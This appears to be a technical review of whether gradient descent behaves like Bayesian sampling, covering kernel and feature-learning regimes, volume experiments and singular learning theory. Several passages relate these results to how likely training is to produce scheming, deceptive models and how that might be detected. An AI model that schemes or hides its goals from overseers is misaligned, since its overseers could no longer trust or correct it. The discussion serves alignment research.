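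The maximal update parametrisation (µP) divides the output by √n, so that training is stable at a constant learning rate, and enlarges the updates to the first layer, which would otherwise stay almost fixed. Every layer then changes as much as it can without diverging. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable scaling in their family with this property. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) extends a similar uniqueness result to transformers and to optimisers such as Adam.

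The theorem that there are only two kinds of limit excludes a conceivable third, in which an infinitely wide network follows the NTK equation plus some higher-order corrections. The proof assumes that φ is tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU, and that the number of training steps stays fixed while the width grows. Some condition on φ is necessary, because a linear network that trains only its first layer learns features and also follows a fixed kernel. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) finds a similar split between feature learning and an "operator regime", a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel regime in which pretraining is again useless.

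### What the theorem means for volume

In a feature-learning limit, the network starts as the zero function, and its output at every later step is deterministic. Yang and Hu call this "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective", since there is no spread of functions for a posterior to describe. For a given order of the data, P_SGD(f|S) puts all its probability on one function. Path dependence is low in one respect, because the random initialization no longer affects the result, but this doesn't come from sampling a posterior.

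Predicting training from volume also faces a more direct problem. At the start, a µP network differs from a standard one only in that its output is √n times smaller. Dividing an output by √n doesn't change its sign, so at every width, both parametrisations give a two-class classifier the same volume and the same posterior probability given a set of labels. Yet at infinite width, the standard network trains with a fixed kernel, while the µP network learns features. Volume can't explain any resulting difference between the trained classifiers. Mingard and colleagues could reply that such differences are second-order, like the effects of batch size, and the theorem doesn't establish how large they are.

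The theorem also doesn't establish how close any particular finite network is to either limit. Yang and Hu stress that finite networks in the standard parametrisation do learn features. Their main experiment used Word2Vec, an early method that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text. In the NTK limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in the µP limit the two groups separated. Finite networks came closer to the µP limit as they grew wider, but they used µP too, so the result doesn't show which limit better describes a large network with standard scaling.

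### Different answers from the same data

Width is not needed to see the effect of the regime on inductive bias. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solve a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

f(x) = β_1 x_1 + … + β_d x_d, with β_i = u_i² − v_i².

Every u_i and v_i starts at the same value α, so the model starts as the zero function whatever α is. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with target y = 2. Any coefficients with β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 fit it. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both inputs. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which ignores the first input.

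With squared loss and tiny steps, training ends at

β_1 = 2α² sinh ν and β_2 = 2α² sinh 2ν,

where ν takes whatever value makes the model fit the example. The table gives the result for several starting values. The output on the new input (1, 0) is β_1.

| Starting weight α | β_1, the output at (1, 0) | β_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
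| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The architecture, the data and the starting function are the same in every row. Large starting weights lead to the least-squares solution, as kernel theory predicts, while starting weights approaching zero lead to the sparse solution.

This happens because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its current size, so the weights grow multiplicatively. The second input is twice as large as the first, so if u_1 has grown by a factor g, u_2 has grown by g². When α is large, both growth factors stay close to 1 and the coefficients grow in the ratio 1 to 2. When α is 0.01, u_2 has to grow about 100-fold to reach 1. In that time u_1 grows only about 10-fold, to 0.1, which makes β_1 about 0.01.

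The tangent kernel changes accordingly. It measures the similarity of two inputs by a weighted dot product, with weight 4(u_i² + v_i²) on coordinate i. The two weights start equal, but after training from α = 0.01, the second is about 100 times the first, so the model has learned which coordinate matters. A change like this would undermine Belrose and Pope's argument from low-frequency bias.

In the kernel regime, the result also depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights. If the weights for the first input start twice as large as those for the second, the large-α solution moves from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5). The small-α solution is still (0, 1).

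The difference matters more with many inputs. Woodworth and colleagues consider a target that depends on r of d inputs, with Gaussian data and a little noise. Training from very small starting weights generalises well with on the order of r log d examples, while the kernel solution needs on the order of d. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

But the sparse limit can be hard to reach. For x = (1, 1.1) and target 1.1, the sparse solution is again (0, 1), but α has to be about 10^−11 to bring β_1 down to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this two-layer model can need exponentially small starting weights to approach the sparse limit, while moderately large ones are enough for the kernel limit. Versions with three or more layers reach the sparse limit much more easily.

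Widening the model to k hidden units per input connects the example with µP. The regime then depends on √k times the typical size of the starting output. NTK scaling keeps the starting output at order 1, so this product grows without limit as k increases, and the model enters the kernel regime. Multiplying the output by 1/k, as in the linear network above, keeps the product constant, and the model remains between the two extremes.

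Ordinary networks may also lie between the kernel and feature-learning regimes. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST from starting weights of different sizes. Test error was about 1.4 per cent for starting weights up to twice the usual size and about 2.4 per cent for those at least 50 times the usual size. The usual size put the network just outside the kernel regime. Kernel theory may therefore be a fair approximation for some ordinary networks, even though it does not capture a change that nearly halves their error.

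The two-input example counts against the kernel approximation, but not against Bayesian sampling in general. Suppose the u_i and v_i are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation α, and a Bayesian procedure keeps only the draws that fit the example. For small α, the prior density of the coefficients falls roughly like exp(−(|β_1| + |β_2|) / 2α²). The posterior therefore concentrates on the fitting solution with the smallest |β_1| + |β_2|, which is again (0, 1). A critic who shows that a network is not a kernel machine still needs a separate argument that training doesn't sample a posterior.

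### Functions that a fixed kernel learns slowly

Some functions take far more data to learn with any fixed kernel than with a trained network. In one example, each input is a list of d random signs, +1 or −1, and the target is the product of three of them. The learner doesn't know which three. For d = 1,000 there are about 166 million such products, all uncorrelated with one another.

A kernel machine trained on m examples outputs a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input. The kernel and the inputs determine these functions, and the targets affect only the weights. Because the possible products are uncorrelated, m functions can capture on average at most m / 166,000,000 of a product's variance, or 0.6 per cent with a million examples. The only assumption about the kernel is that it does not depend on the targets, so the argument covers the NTK and the mean prediction of the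 NNGP. A learner that considered only triple products would need about 30 examples, since each example rules out roughly half of the remaining candidates.

Gradient descent can do much better than a kernel if the target also has simpler parts. Consider

x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3.

The first term depends on x_1 alone, so early training strengthens the weights on x_1. Hidden units that respond to x_1 make the term x_1 x_2 easier to detect, and learning that term makes the last one easier to detect. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) formalizes this. A function has the property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The property is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network trained with SGD to learn the function from on the order of d examples. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the last term.

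The product x_1 x_2 x_3 on its own lacks the property, because it introduces three inputs at once. Feature learning therefore doesn't help with some functions that have short descriptions. The theorem also assumes that the number of relevant inputs is small and stays fixed as d grows, that the network has mean-field scaling, and that SGD uses each example only once. The lower bound for kernels is an average over all the possible targets, so it doesn't rule out good performance by a kernel that happens to suit the right three inputs. Language may have easy patterns that lead to harder ones in a similar way, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

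### The exchange with Wentworth

The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, by the pseudonymous contributor interstice, brought these objections to the Alignment Forum. Its main argument concerns transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another with much less data. The usual explanation for why this works is that hidden units that learned to detect curves or elements of grammar in the first task are useful in the second. In the kernel limit, training on the first task doesn't change the hidden units, so it can't make them more useful for the second.

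Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in the kernel limit is no better than a random start if a new output layer replaces the old one, even when fine-tuning updates the whole network. In the post, interstice concluded that the match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling may break down on tasks that need learned features, because sampling a very wide network at random is equivalent to Gaussian-process regression.

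John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, first doubted that an argument about one training step would hold for a whole training run, but he withdrew this objection after reading the proof by Jacot and colleagues. He still doubted the interpretation, because a feature might be a pattern across many units instead of the activity of one. At first interstice replied that the tiny changes in individual units would be negligible in any such pattern, but later agreed that some patterns do change by order 1. The network's output is one such pattern, since it is a weighted sum of hidden units. Wentworth was therefore right that "the features do not change" is too strong. But a few changed patterns among a vast number of units do not alter the kernel, which determines what the network learns next, so the argument about transfer still holds.

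Wentworth also pointed out that pretraining changes the function that fine-tuning starts from. In response, interstice made the weaker claim that kernels do "the minimal amount" of transfer. To make this exact, suppose pretraining ends at a function g, the network keeps its output layer, and the new target is h. Kernel regression then has to learn the difference h − g, and its error on a new input is the part of that difference it fails to predict from the new examples. If h equals g, there is no error. If h is −g, the difference is −2g and the error is twice what it would have been without pretraining. A network that had learned useful features could solve this task by reversing the signs of its output weights.

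Another commenter suggested that useful features might already exist in a large random network. Pruning experiments partly support this, because removing the right connections from an untrained network can leave one that performs well. In reply, interstice argued that a ready-made car detector would be extremely rare among random units. The kernel averages over all units, so a few detectors would have a negligible effect on it. Pruning avoids this problem because it selects the useful parts, which a fixed kernel can't do.

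Wentworth's remaining argument was that kernel models captured everything important about how networks perform on their original task, and that transfer was unlikely to need a separate explanation. The one study of transfer with kernels that he had found turned out to support the other side, since it trained the network with SGD before computing the kernel. A second study, which interstice supplied, compared SGD with the kernel from the start of training and found that the kernel fell further behind on harder tasks. Wentworth said this moved him "moderately" towards the view that kernels don't learn features. The discussion established that kernel limits can't explain the benefits of pretraining, but not how much the inductive bias of SGD differs from that of a kernel on a single task.

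As interstice also pointed out, the simplicity bound allows a simple function to have a small volume, whereas a true simplicity prior would give every simple function a large one. At the time, interstice only suspected that kernel methods fall short of such a prior. The triple products support that suspicion, because it takes only about 27 bits to specify which three of the 1,000 inputs matter, yet a kernel needs at least 83 million examples to capture half the variance of an average product.

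### The exchange with Mingard

Mingard replied to interstice in a separate discussion and urged people to distinguish random sampling from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process describes only the network's outputs, not the weights in each layer. He thought a very wide network sampled at random might therefore have learned features even though its distribution over functions was the same as if only the last layer had been trained.

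Mingard also proposed that feature learning lets a network be smaller but doesn't improve its inductive bias. A network that is barely large enough to represent the target can't fit it with random early layers, so those layers have to adapt. A very wide network has enough random units to fit the target by adjusting only the last layer. His example of a network that has to learn features was ResNet-18, an image classifier whose layers are at least 100 times narrower than its input of about 200,000 numbers.

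interstice was right about infinitely wide networks. During the discussion, interstice found a paper showing that conditioning on the training data changes the distribution of the weights only in the last layer. Pleiss and Cunningham's criterion explains why. At infinite width, almost every draw of the hidden weights gives the outputs the same covariance, so the training data are equally probable under almost every draw. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the data then leaves the distribution of the hidden weights unchanged.

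The same reasoning fails for narrow networks, as Mingard expected. The narrowest network has a single hidden unit and computes f(x) = a w x, where a and w have standard Gaussian priors. Before any data, the probability that w lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is 38 per cent. Among the draws that output exactly 1 at x = 1, the probability is about 5 per cent, because a small w would need an improbably large a. Keeping only the random draws that fit the data can therefore change what a hidden layer computes, without any gradient descent.

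Sampling and SGD may still learn different features. Since SGD can learn features at infinite width and random sampling can't, interstice argued that the two probably work by different mechanisms and have different inductive biases. But SGD learns features at infinite width only under scalings such as µP. Another participant objected that developers were not using that scaling, so the features in real networks might arise in some other way, possibly one that random sampling shares. Mingard called his own view a conjecture and said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison between SGD and the posterior of the same finite network.

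## Bayesian accounts that do not rely on a kernel

Mingard said he would accept his own conjecture only after a rigorous comparison between SGD and the posterior of the same finite network. Such a comparison needs no kernel, because P_B(f|S) is defined at any width as the probability of f among randomly drawn weights that fit the data. Several groups have tried this comparison with small networks. Others have replaced the Gaussian process with a theory of the volume around each solution in a finite network, or have tried to measure that volume directly.

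### Guessing weights until they fit

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition almost literally. Its "guess and check" method redraws every weight uniformly at random until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. With few training examples, the accepted networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD. The paper proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalise well occupy far more of weight space than solutions that generalise badly. On this hypothesis, SGD finds good solutions mainly because of their larger volume.

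Guess and check is too slow for all but the smallest problems. A random labelling of 16 images in two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and for 32 images the chance is about 1 in 4.3 billion. For larger problems, the conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) compare SGD with two other methods that use no gradients, on 100 to 1,000 images in ten classes. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other searches at random near the best network found so far. These methods also generalised about as well as SGD, but they improve an existing network step by step, so they don't sample solutions in proportion to volume. Their success is evidence that good generalisation doesn't require gradients, but it isn't much evidence about the posterior.

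Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and reached a different conclusion. They used each method to produce 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales the weights according to the size of the layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent, while that of guess and check hardly changed.

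The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number rescales the outputs without changing any label. It strongly affects SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny by the time the last label becomes correct. The gradients then almost vanish, and training leaves the boundary between the classes close to some of the examples. When the starting weights are smaller, SGD continues to move the boundary away from the examples. The posterior over labels is the same at either scale, so volume cannot explain a gain of almost 13 percentage points.

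Part of the disagreement is about what it means to fit the data. Guess and check accepts any network that labels the training data correctly, whereas SGD usually keeps lowering the loss after the labels are right. But this extra training does not fully explain why SGD networks are more accurate. Peleg and Hein also examined SGD networks after a single pass through the data, when their losses, adjusted for the scale of the weights, were similar to those from guess and check. At equal adjusted loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate. When they started SGD from networks found by guess and check, training improved almost all of them.

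### Width, depth and the amount of data

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three architectures on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. Wider networks generalised better after SGD. Under guess and check, the chance that a random network fitted the data stayed about the same, as did accuracy, apart from a small gain for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

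Chiang and colleagues had found that guess and check improved with width too, but they compared networks at equal loss after dividing each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. When Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by an estimate of how fast it changes with the input, guess and check got worse with width. Because the result depends on the adjustment, plain test accuracy, which needs none, is the safer guide here.

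Depth had a different effect. Extra layers made guess and check less accurate, and they either made SGD worse or failed to improve it. Random deep networks also fitted the training data less often. Because both methods did worse, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful. The direction of these effects may depend on the model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of matrices, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth.

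Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues had estimated volumes with larger training sets, using methods from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the solutions with the most volume generalised as well as SGD's or better, although in one case this advantage disappeared in wide networks. Pakman and colleagues studied intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

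They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, so they could measure volume by counting settings of the weights. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights and thus 2^75,958 settings. To count them they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps an estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability equal to the estimate for the current combination divided by the estimate for the new one, capped at 1, and then raises the estimate for the combination where the walk ends up. The walk gradually becomes less likely to move to common combinations, until it visits all combinations about equally often and the estimates give their relative volumes. The longest run took 645 hours.

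The table gives the results for the smallest network. The third column is the test accuracy at which networks with no training errors have the most volume, which is the accuracy random sampling would almost always give. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent on the full training set.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
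|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

The gap in accuracy narrows with more data, from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Wider and deeper networks mostly followed the same pattern. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume becomes more important as data accumulate. This agrees with Mingard and colleagues, who found a closer match with larger training sets. But accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so any two methods that keep improving must eventually converge. Measured by the ratio of error rates, random sampling fell further behind on MNIST between 30 and 600 images, for all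 three architectures, and caught up on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence for convergence is therefore weaker than the gap in accuracy suggests. The comparison also may not apply to ordinary networks, because networks with binary weights need a special training method.

If random sampling and SGD agreed, researchers could in principle estimate how often training produces a schemer by sampling models that fit the data and examining them, without training any. Nobody could find such models for a language model by guessing parameters at random. All these experiments also compare average accuracy on images like the training images, and two methods with equal accuracy there could still tend to produce models that behave differently in situations the training data leave open. Peleg and Hein's results give a reason to expect such a difference, because SGD favours wide margins even where volume does not.

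### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a way to calculate how much posterior probability concentrates around each kind of solution without sampling whole networks. It applies to models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

The loss of a neural network can be exactly flat in some directions around a solution. In a ReLU network, scaling up the weights into a hidden unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so every solution belongs to a continuous family. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The formulas of classical statistics fail here because they assume that the loss rises in every direction from its minimum.

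If L is the lowest average loss in a region of weight space, let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings there whose loss is within ε of L. As ε shrinks, V(ε) becomes proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a model with d weights and a bowl-shaped minimum, λ is d/2. Flat directions make λ smaller, so one can think of 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

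With n training examples, the posterior weights each setting by e to the power of −n times its loss. Most of the region's posterior weight comes from settings within about 1/n of the minimum, whose volume is roughly n^(−λ). The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

F ≈ n·L + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards degeneracy. Because n grows faster than log n, a more accurate solution wins eventually, but a more degenerate one can win for a long time first.

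A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates this:

f(x) = u x1 + max(v, 0) x2.

The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the targets are x1 + 0.1 x2 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Before training, u is uniform between 0 and 2 and v between −1 and 1. The average loss, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is

½ (u − 1)² + ½ (max(v, 0) − 0.1)².

The exact solution is u = 1 and v = 0.1. Both weights have to be right, so λ = 1. If v is negative, the model ignores x2, which raises the loss by 0.005. Only u has to be right in this degenerate solution, so λ = 1/2. The free energies are log n for the exact solution and 0.005n + ½ log n for the degenerate one, so the degenerate solution has the lower free energy until n is about 650.

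The table gives the exact posterior probability that v is negative, ignoring random differences between datasets, and the corresponding probability for gradient descent with tiny steps.

| Training examples | Posterior probability that the model ignores x2 | Same for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 425 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

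The exact crossover is at 425 examples instead of 650 because the formula leaves out terms that don't grow with n. Gradient descent has no crossover. When v starts negative, max(v, 0) is zero and so is the gradient for v, so v stays where it started. When v starts positive, it moves to 0.1. Half of all runs therefore ignore x2 however much data there is. The posterior can compare the two solutions only because it takes every setting into account, while a single run of gradient descent uses only the gradient at its current setting.

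If an honest model and a schemer had exactly the same loss, the first term of the free energy would cancel, and the posterior would favour the model with the smaller λ by a factor of about n^Δ, where Δ is the difference in λ. This advantage grows with the amount of data, unlike the fixed number of bits in the toy odds calculation. With a billion examples and a Δ of 5, the factor is 10^45. But a difference in loss of about 10^−7 nats per example in the other model's favour would cancel it (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Nobody has measured the difference in loss or in λ, but if a schemer's extra reasoning slightly harms its performance, as Carlsmith suggests, that could matter more than a substantial difference in degeneracy.

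### Skalse's objection and the replies

*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post that introduced the theory to many alignment researchers, starts from the claim that "overparametrized" networks are not really overparametrised. On this view, λ is the proper parameter count, and networks generalise because the posterior favours solutions with small λ.

Skalse, who supports the Bayesian picture in general, doubts that this explains generalisation. The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour degenerate solutions, but it does not specify which functions those are. Explaining why networks generalise also requires showing that the degenerate functions are the kind that tend to be true of real data. The two-weight model illustrates this gap. If 1 − max(v, 0) replaces max(v, 0), every negative v gives x2 a weight of 1, and ignoring x2 requires v to be exactly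 1. The free energy formula still applies, but the degenerate solution now uses both inputs, so the original preference for ignoring x2 came from the way the model was written.

One reply is that ordinary architectures do link degeneracy to simplicity. If a function needs few hidden units, the weights into the others can vary freely, which lowers λ, so λ is a reasonable measure of how much of the network a solution uses. But λ is not the length of the function's shortest description, for the same reason that copying a binary number is hard for a fully connected network even though the rule is short. An argument about goals would require knowing how much of a network each goal uses, and a short description in English is a poor guide to that.

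Another, more modest reply treats λ as something to measure. Researchers estimate a local version by adding noise to a trained network's weights to sample the nearby posterior, then measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates many flat directions. Researchers can use this estimate to track how a network changes during training even if the theory doesn't explain why the network generalises. The estimate doesn't identify what the network has learned, so two models with different goals could have the same λ.

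Skalse's objection would remain even if SGD were a perfect Bayesian sampler, which it is not known to be. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between SGD and the posterior as an important open problem. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) described the same gap, noting that the theory concerns Bayesian inference, which takes too much computation to use in practice, while developers train with local search.

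### A posterior limited by where SGD can go

In *Almost Bayesian* (2025, appeared at ICLR 2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to close the gap by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. The pores are the regions of low loss, and λ describes how their volume shrinks as the permitted loss decreases.

In ordinary diffusion, the typical distance from the start grows like the square root of time. Narrow channels and dead ends slow it down. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the distance as growing like t^(1/k), with k above 2, and take from the physics of porous materials the relation

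k = 2λ / d_s.

Here d_s, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly the diffusion reaches new places. They then average over fine detail up to some length ξ, which gives a diffusion coefficient of D = ξ^(2−k). If training settles into a steady state within a region, the probability density of each setting there is proportional to

e^(−L(w)/D),

with the scale of the gradient term set to 1. For m training examples, the likelihood in the Bayesian posterior is e^(−m L(w)). Raising SGD's density to the power mD and multiplying by the prior therefore gives the posterior. In statistics, raising a distribution to a power is called tempering, so SGD samples a tempered posterior, and the amount of tempering depends on how freely it can move.

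The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, noise that can be treated as equal in all directions late in training, a roughly constant λ within the region, and a local steady state. Under these assumptions, the result relates SGD to the posterior within a region, but it doesn't give the probability of entering one region instead of another. In the model with u and v, training settles into the correct values for whichever half it started in, and the even split between the halves comes entirely from where training starts.

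Hennick and De Baerdemacker first checked how far weights move in three small language models during continued training on simple stories. A power law fit the distances closely (R² of 0.98). They obtained d_s from the same fit, so its closeness supports slow diffusion but doesn't test the link to the posterior. The exponent 1/k was about 0.33 for two of the models and 0.49 for the largest, which is almost ordinary diffusion.

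To test the posterior, they trained 500 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the trained networks into clusters and compared how often SGD and a noisy training method that approximates the posterior ended in each cluster. The SGD distribution was more concentrated in one cluster than the posterior was. After tempering, the two distributions were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

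Two choices in the experiment make this agreement less impressive. The researchers started the posterior sampler from SGD's own solutions, choosing those with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, so the comparison could not reveal high-volume solutions that SGD never reaches. They also chose the value of ξ that made the predicted and observed distributions match best. The theory doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models. In tests on MNIST, λ correlated strongly with how far the weights had moved under SGD, but not under Adam.

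A version of the theory that covered whole training runs would be very useful for studying learned goals, because it would predict how to adjust volume to account for which regions training can reach. If honest models and schemers occupy separate regions, the existing result applies only after training has entered one of them. It does not cover which region training enters, which is the subject of Hubinger's argument for high path dependence.

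### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume instead of deriving it. They move a trained network's weights in a random direction until the outputs have changed by a fixed amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, and repeat this in many directions. They use the resulting distances to estimate the probability that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in this neighbourhood of the trained network. They call this probability the local volume.

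For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate was one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store each one. Either the estimate is far too low, or many of the trained weights lie well outside the range where they normally start.

There is good reason to think the estimate is too low, because in high dimensions random directions nearly always miss the long axes of a shape. For example, an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of length 1 and half of length 10, has 10^500 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Its radius in a typical random direction is about 1.41, which suggests a volume only 10^148 times the ball's. Averaging over all directions would give the correct volume, but that average depends on directions so rare that no practical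 sample contains them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, using information that the Adam optimiser already stores. This raised their estimates considerably. The chance of an estimate being too high by k orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−k), so the result is a reliable lower bound, but nobody knows how far below the true value it is.

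Their main comparison used two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other to make mistakes on a separate set of images, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done, so that it fitted its training data but generalised worse. At the end of training, the badly generalising network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without the improved sampling. Its estimated volume had been larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps. At about the same time, the loss on the separate set of images diverged strongly from the loss on ordinary new images.

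This is what the volume hypothesis predicts, although a comparison of two lower bounds can't prove which true volume is larger. The pattern over time makes an accidental difference less likely. The measurement may also have a practical use, because it distinguished the networks without access to the images that one of them had learned to fail on. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates might one day help detect scheming. They haven't tried this, and a schemer that keeps its behaviour simple might not have a small volume.

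Scherlis and Belrose think it likely that real training does not sample the posterior exactly. One reason is that the noise in SGD is stronger in directions where the loss is steep, which distorts the distribution within each region. They consider a weaker claim more plausible, that the total probability of each low-loss region is proportional to its prior volume. For any two classes of low-loss networks, A and B, they write

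log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (ratio of volumes) + log (ratio of densities),

where density means how many times more likely training makes the average network in a class than random sampling does. Volume is a good guide when its term is larger than the density term.

In the model with u and v, let A contain the networks that ignore x2 and have u within 0.01 of its best value, and let B contain the networks with both weights within 0.01 of their exact values. A has 50 times the volume of B. Gradient descent ends in each class half the time, so relative to random sampling it must make the average network in B 50 times as likely as the average network in A, which means the density term completely cancels the volume term.

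Under the same equation, a count of schemers by volume would need both a volume term and a density term. A local volume covers only the surroundings of a single trained network, so the volume of all schemers would be a sum over an unknown number of separate neighbourhoods. The density term would still be missing. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the share of starting weights from which training reaches a given behaviour. That share is almost exactly P_SGD, and it would include both terms.

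### Kernels that adapt to the data

The objection that posterior sampling excludes feature learning applies to networks whose width goes to infinity while the dataset stays the same size. Other theories let width and dataset size grow together. Given the hidden weights, a network's outputs are Gaussian with a kernel that is an average over h hidden units. Changing this average noticeably requires moving a large share of the units away from their prior, which lowers their log-probability under the prior in proportion to h. Fitting m examples better raises the log-likelihood in proportion to m. The prior therefore dominates and the kernel stays fixed if only h grows, but if m and h grow in proportion, the posterior shifts the kernel by an amount that doesn't vanish.

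The simplest case can be solved by hand. Let

f(x) = [a_1 (w_1·x) + … + a_h (w_h·x)] / √h,

with standard Gaussian weights. Given the output weights a_j, the kernel is q (x·x'), where q is the average of a_j². Before any data, q is close to 1 in a wide network. Suppose the m training inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the targets have a mean square of s. For large m and h in the ratio α = m/h, the posterior concentrates where

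q² − (1 − α) q − α s = 0.

If s, the actual scale of the targets, is 4, then q is 1 when the network has far more units than there are examples, 1.23 with one example per ten units, 2 with one example per unit, and 3.26 with ten examples per unit. It approaches 4 as the number of examples per unit grows further.

In this example only the scale of the kernel adapts. The scale cancels from the mean prediction K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ Y, so adapting it changes the model's confidence but not its mean prediction. Nonlinear hidden units also allow the kernel's shape to change, and with it which inputs count as similar, which is much closer to feature learning. Exact results are easier to obtain for linear networks, and Pakman and colleagues list Hanin and Zlokapa's work on these networks among the theoretical treatments of the volume hypothesis in simplified cases.

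Such theories remove one reason for rejecting the Bayesian picture, since a posterior can involve learned features when there is a lot of data relative to the network's width. The relevant kernel for Belrose and Pope's argument from low-frequency bias would be the adapted one. To apply the theory to goals, someone would have to work out the adapted kernel for a transformer trained on language and show that SGD samples from the corresponding posterior.

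## How well kernel models predict trained networks

Whether a fixed kernel describes ordinary training is partly an empirical question, which researchers test by training a finite network in the usual way and comparing it with a kernel model of the same architecture. Some use the infinite-width kernel, while others use the network's own linearisation. Most direct comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and involve image classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

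### Architecture can reverse the result

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three architectures on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 training images. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 units. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, and only one of these pooled its final layer by averaging over all image positions. The baseline networks used squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay, conditions that favour kernel theory. The table gives test accuracy, including for an ensemble that averages the outputs of 64 networks.

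| Architecture | Single network | Ensemble of 64 | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80% | 84% | 77% | 78% |

For the two architectures without pooling, both kernels beat a single network by about ten points, but an ensemble of networks catches up. The single networks therefore do worse mainly because of random variation between runs, which the kernel's mean prediction leaves out. The pooled network beats its kernels, and averaging several networks increases its lead. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) had argued that infinite Bayesian networks lagged behind the best finite networks partly because their kernel is fixed, which prevents them from learning representations. In the baseline results, only the pooled architecture fits that explanation. Even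 there, a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels brought the kernels to within one or two points of the network.

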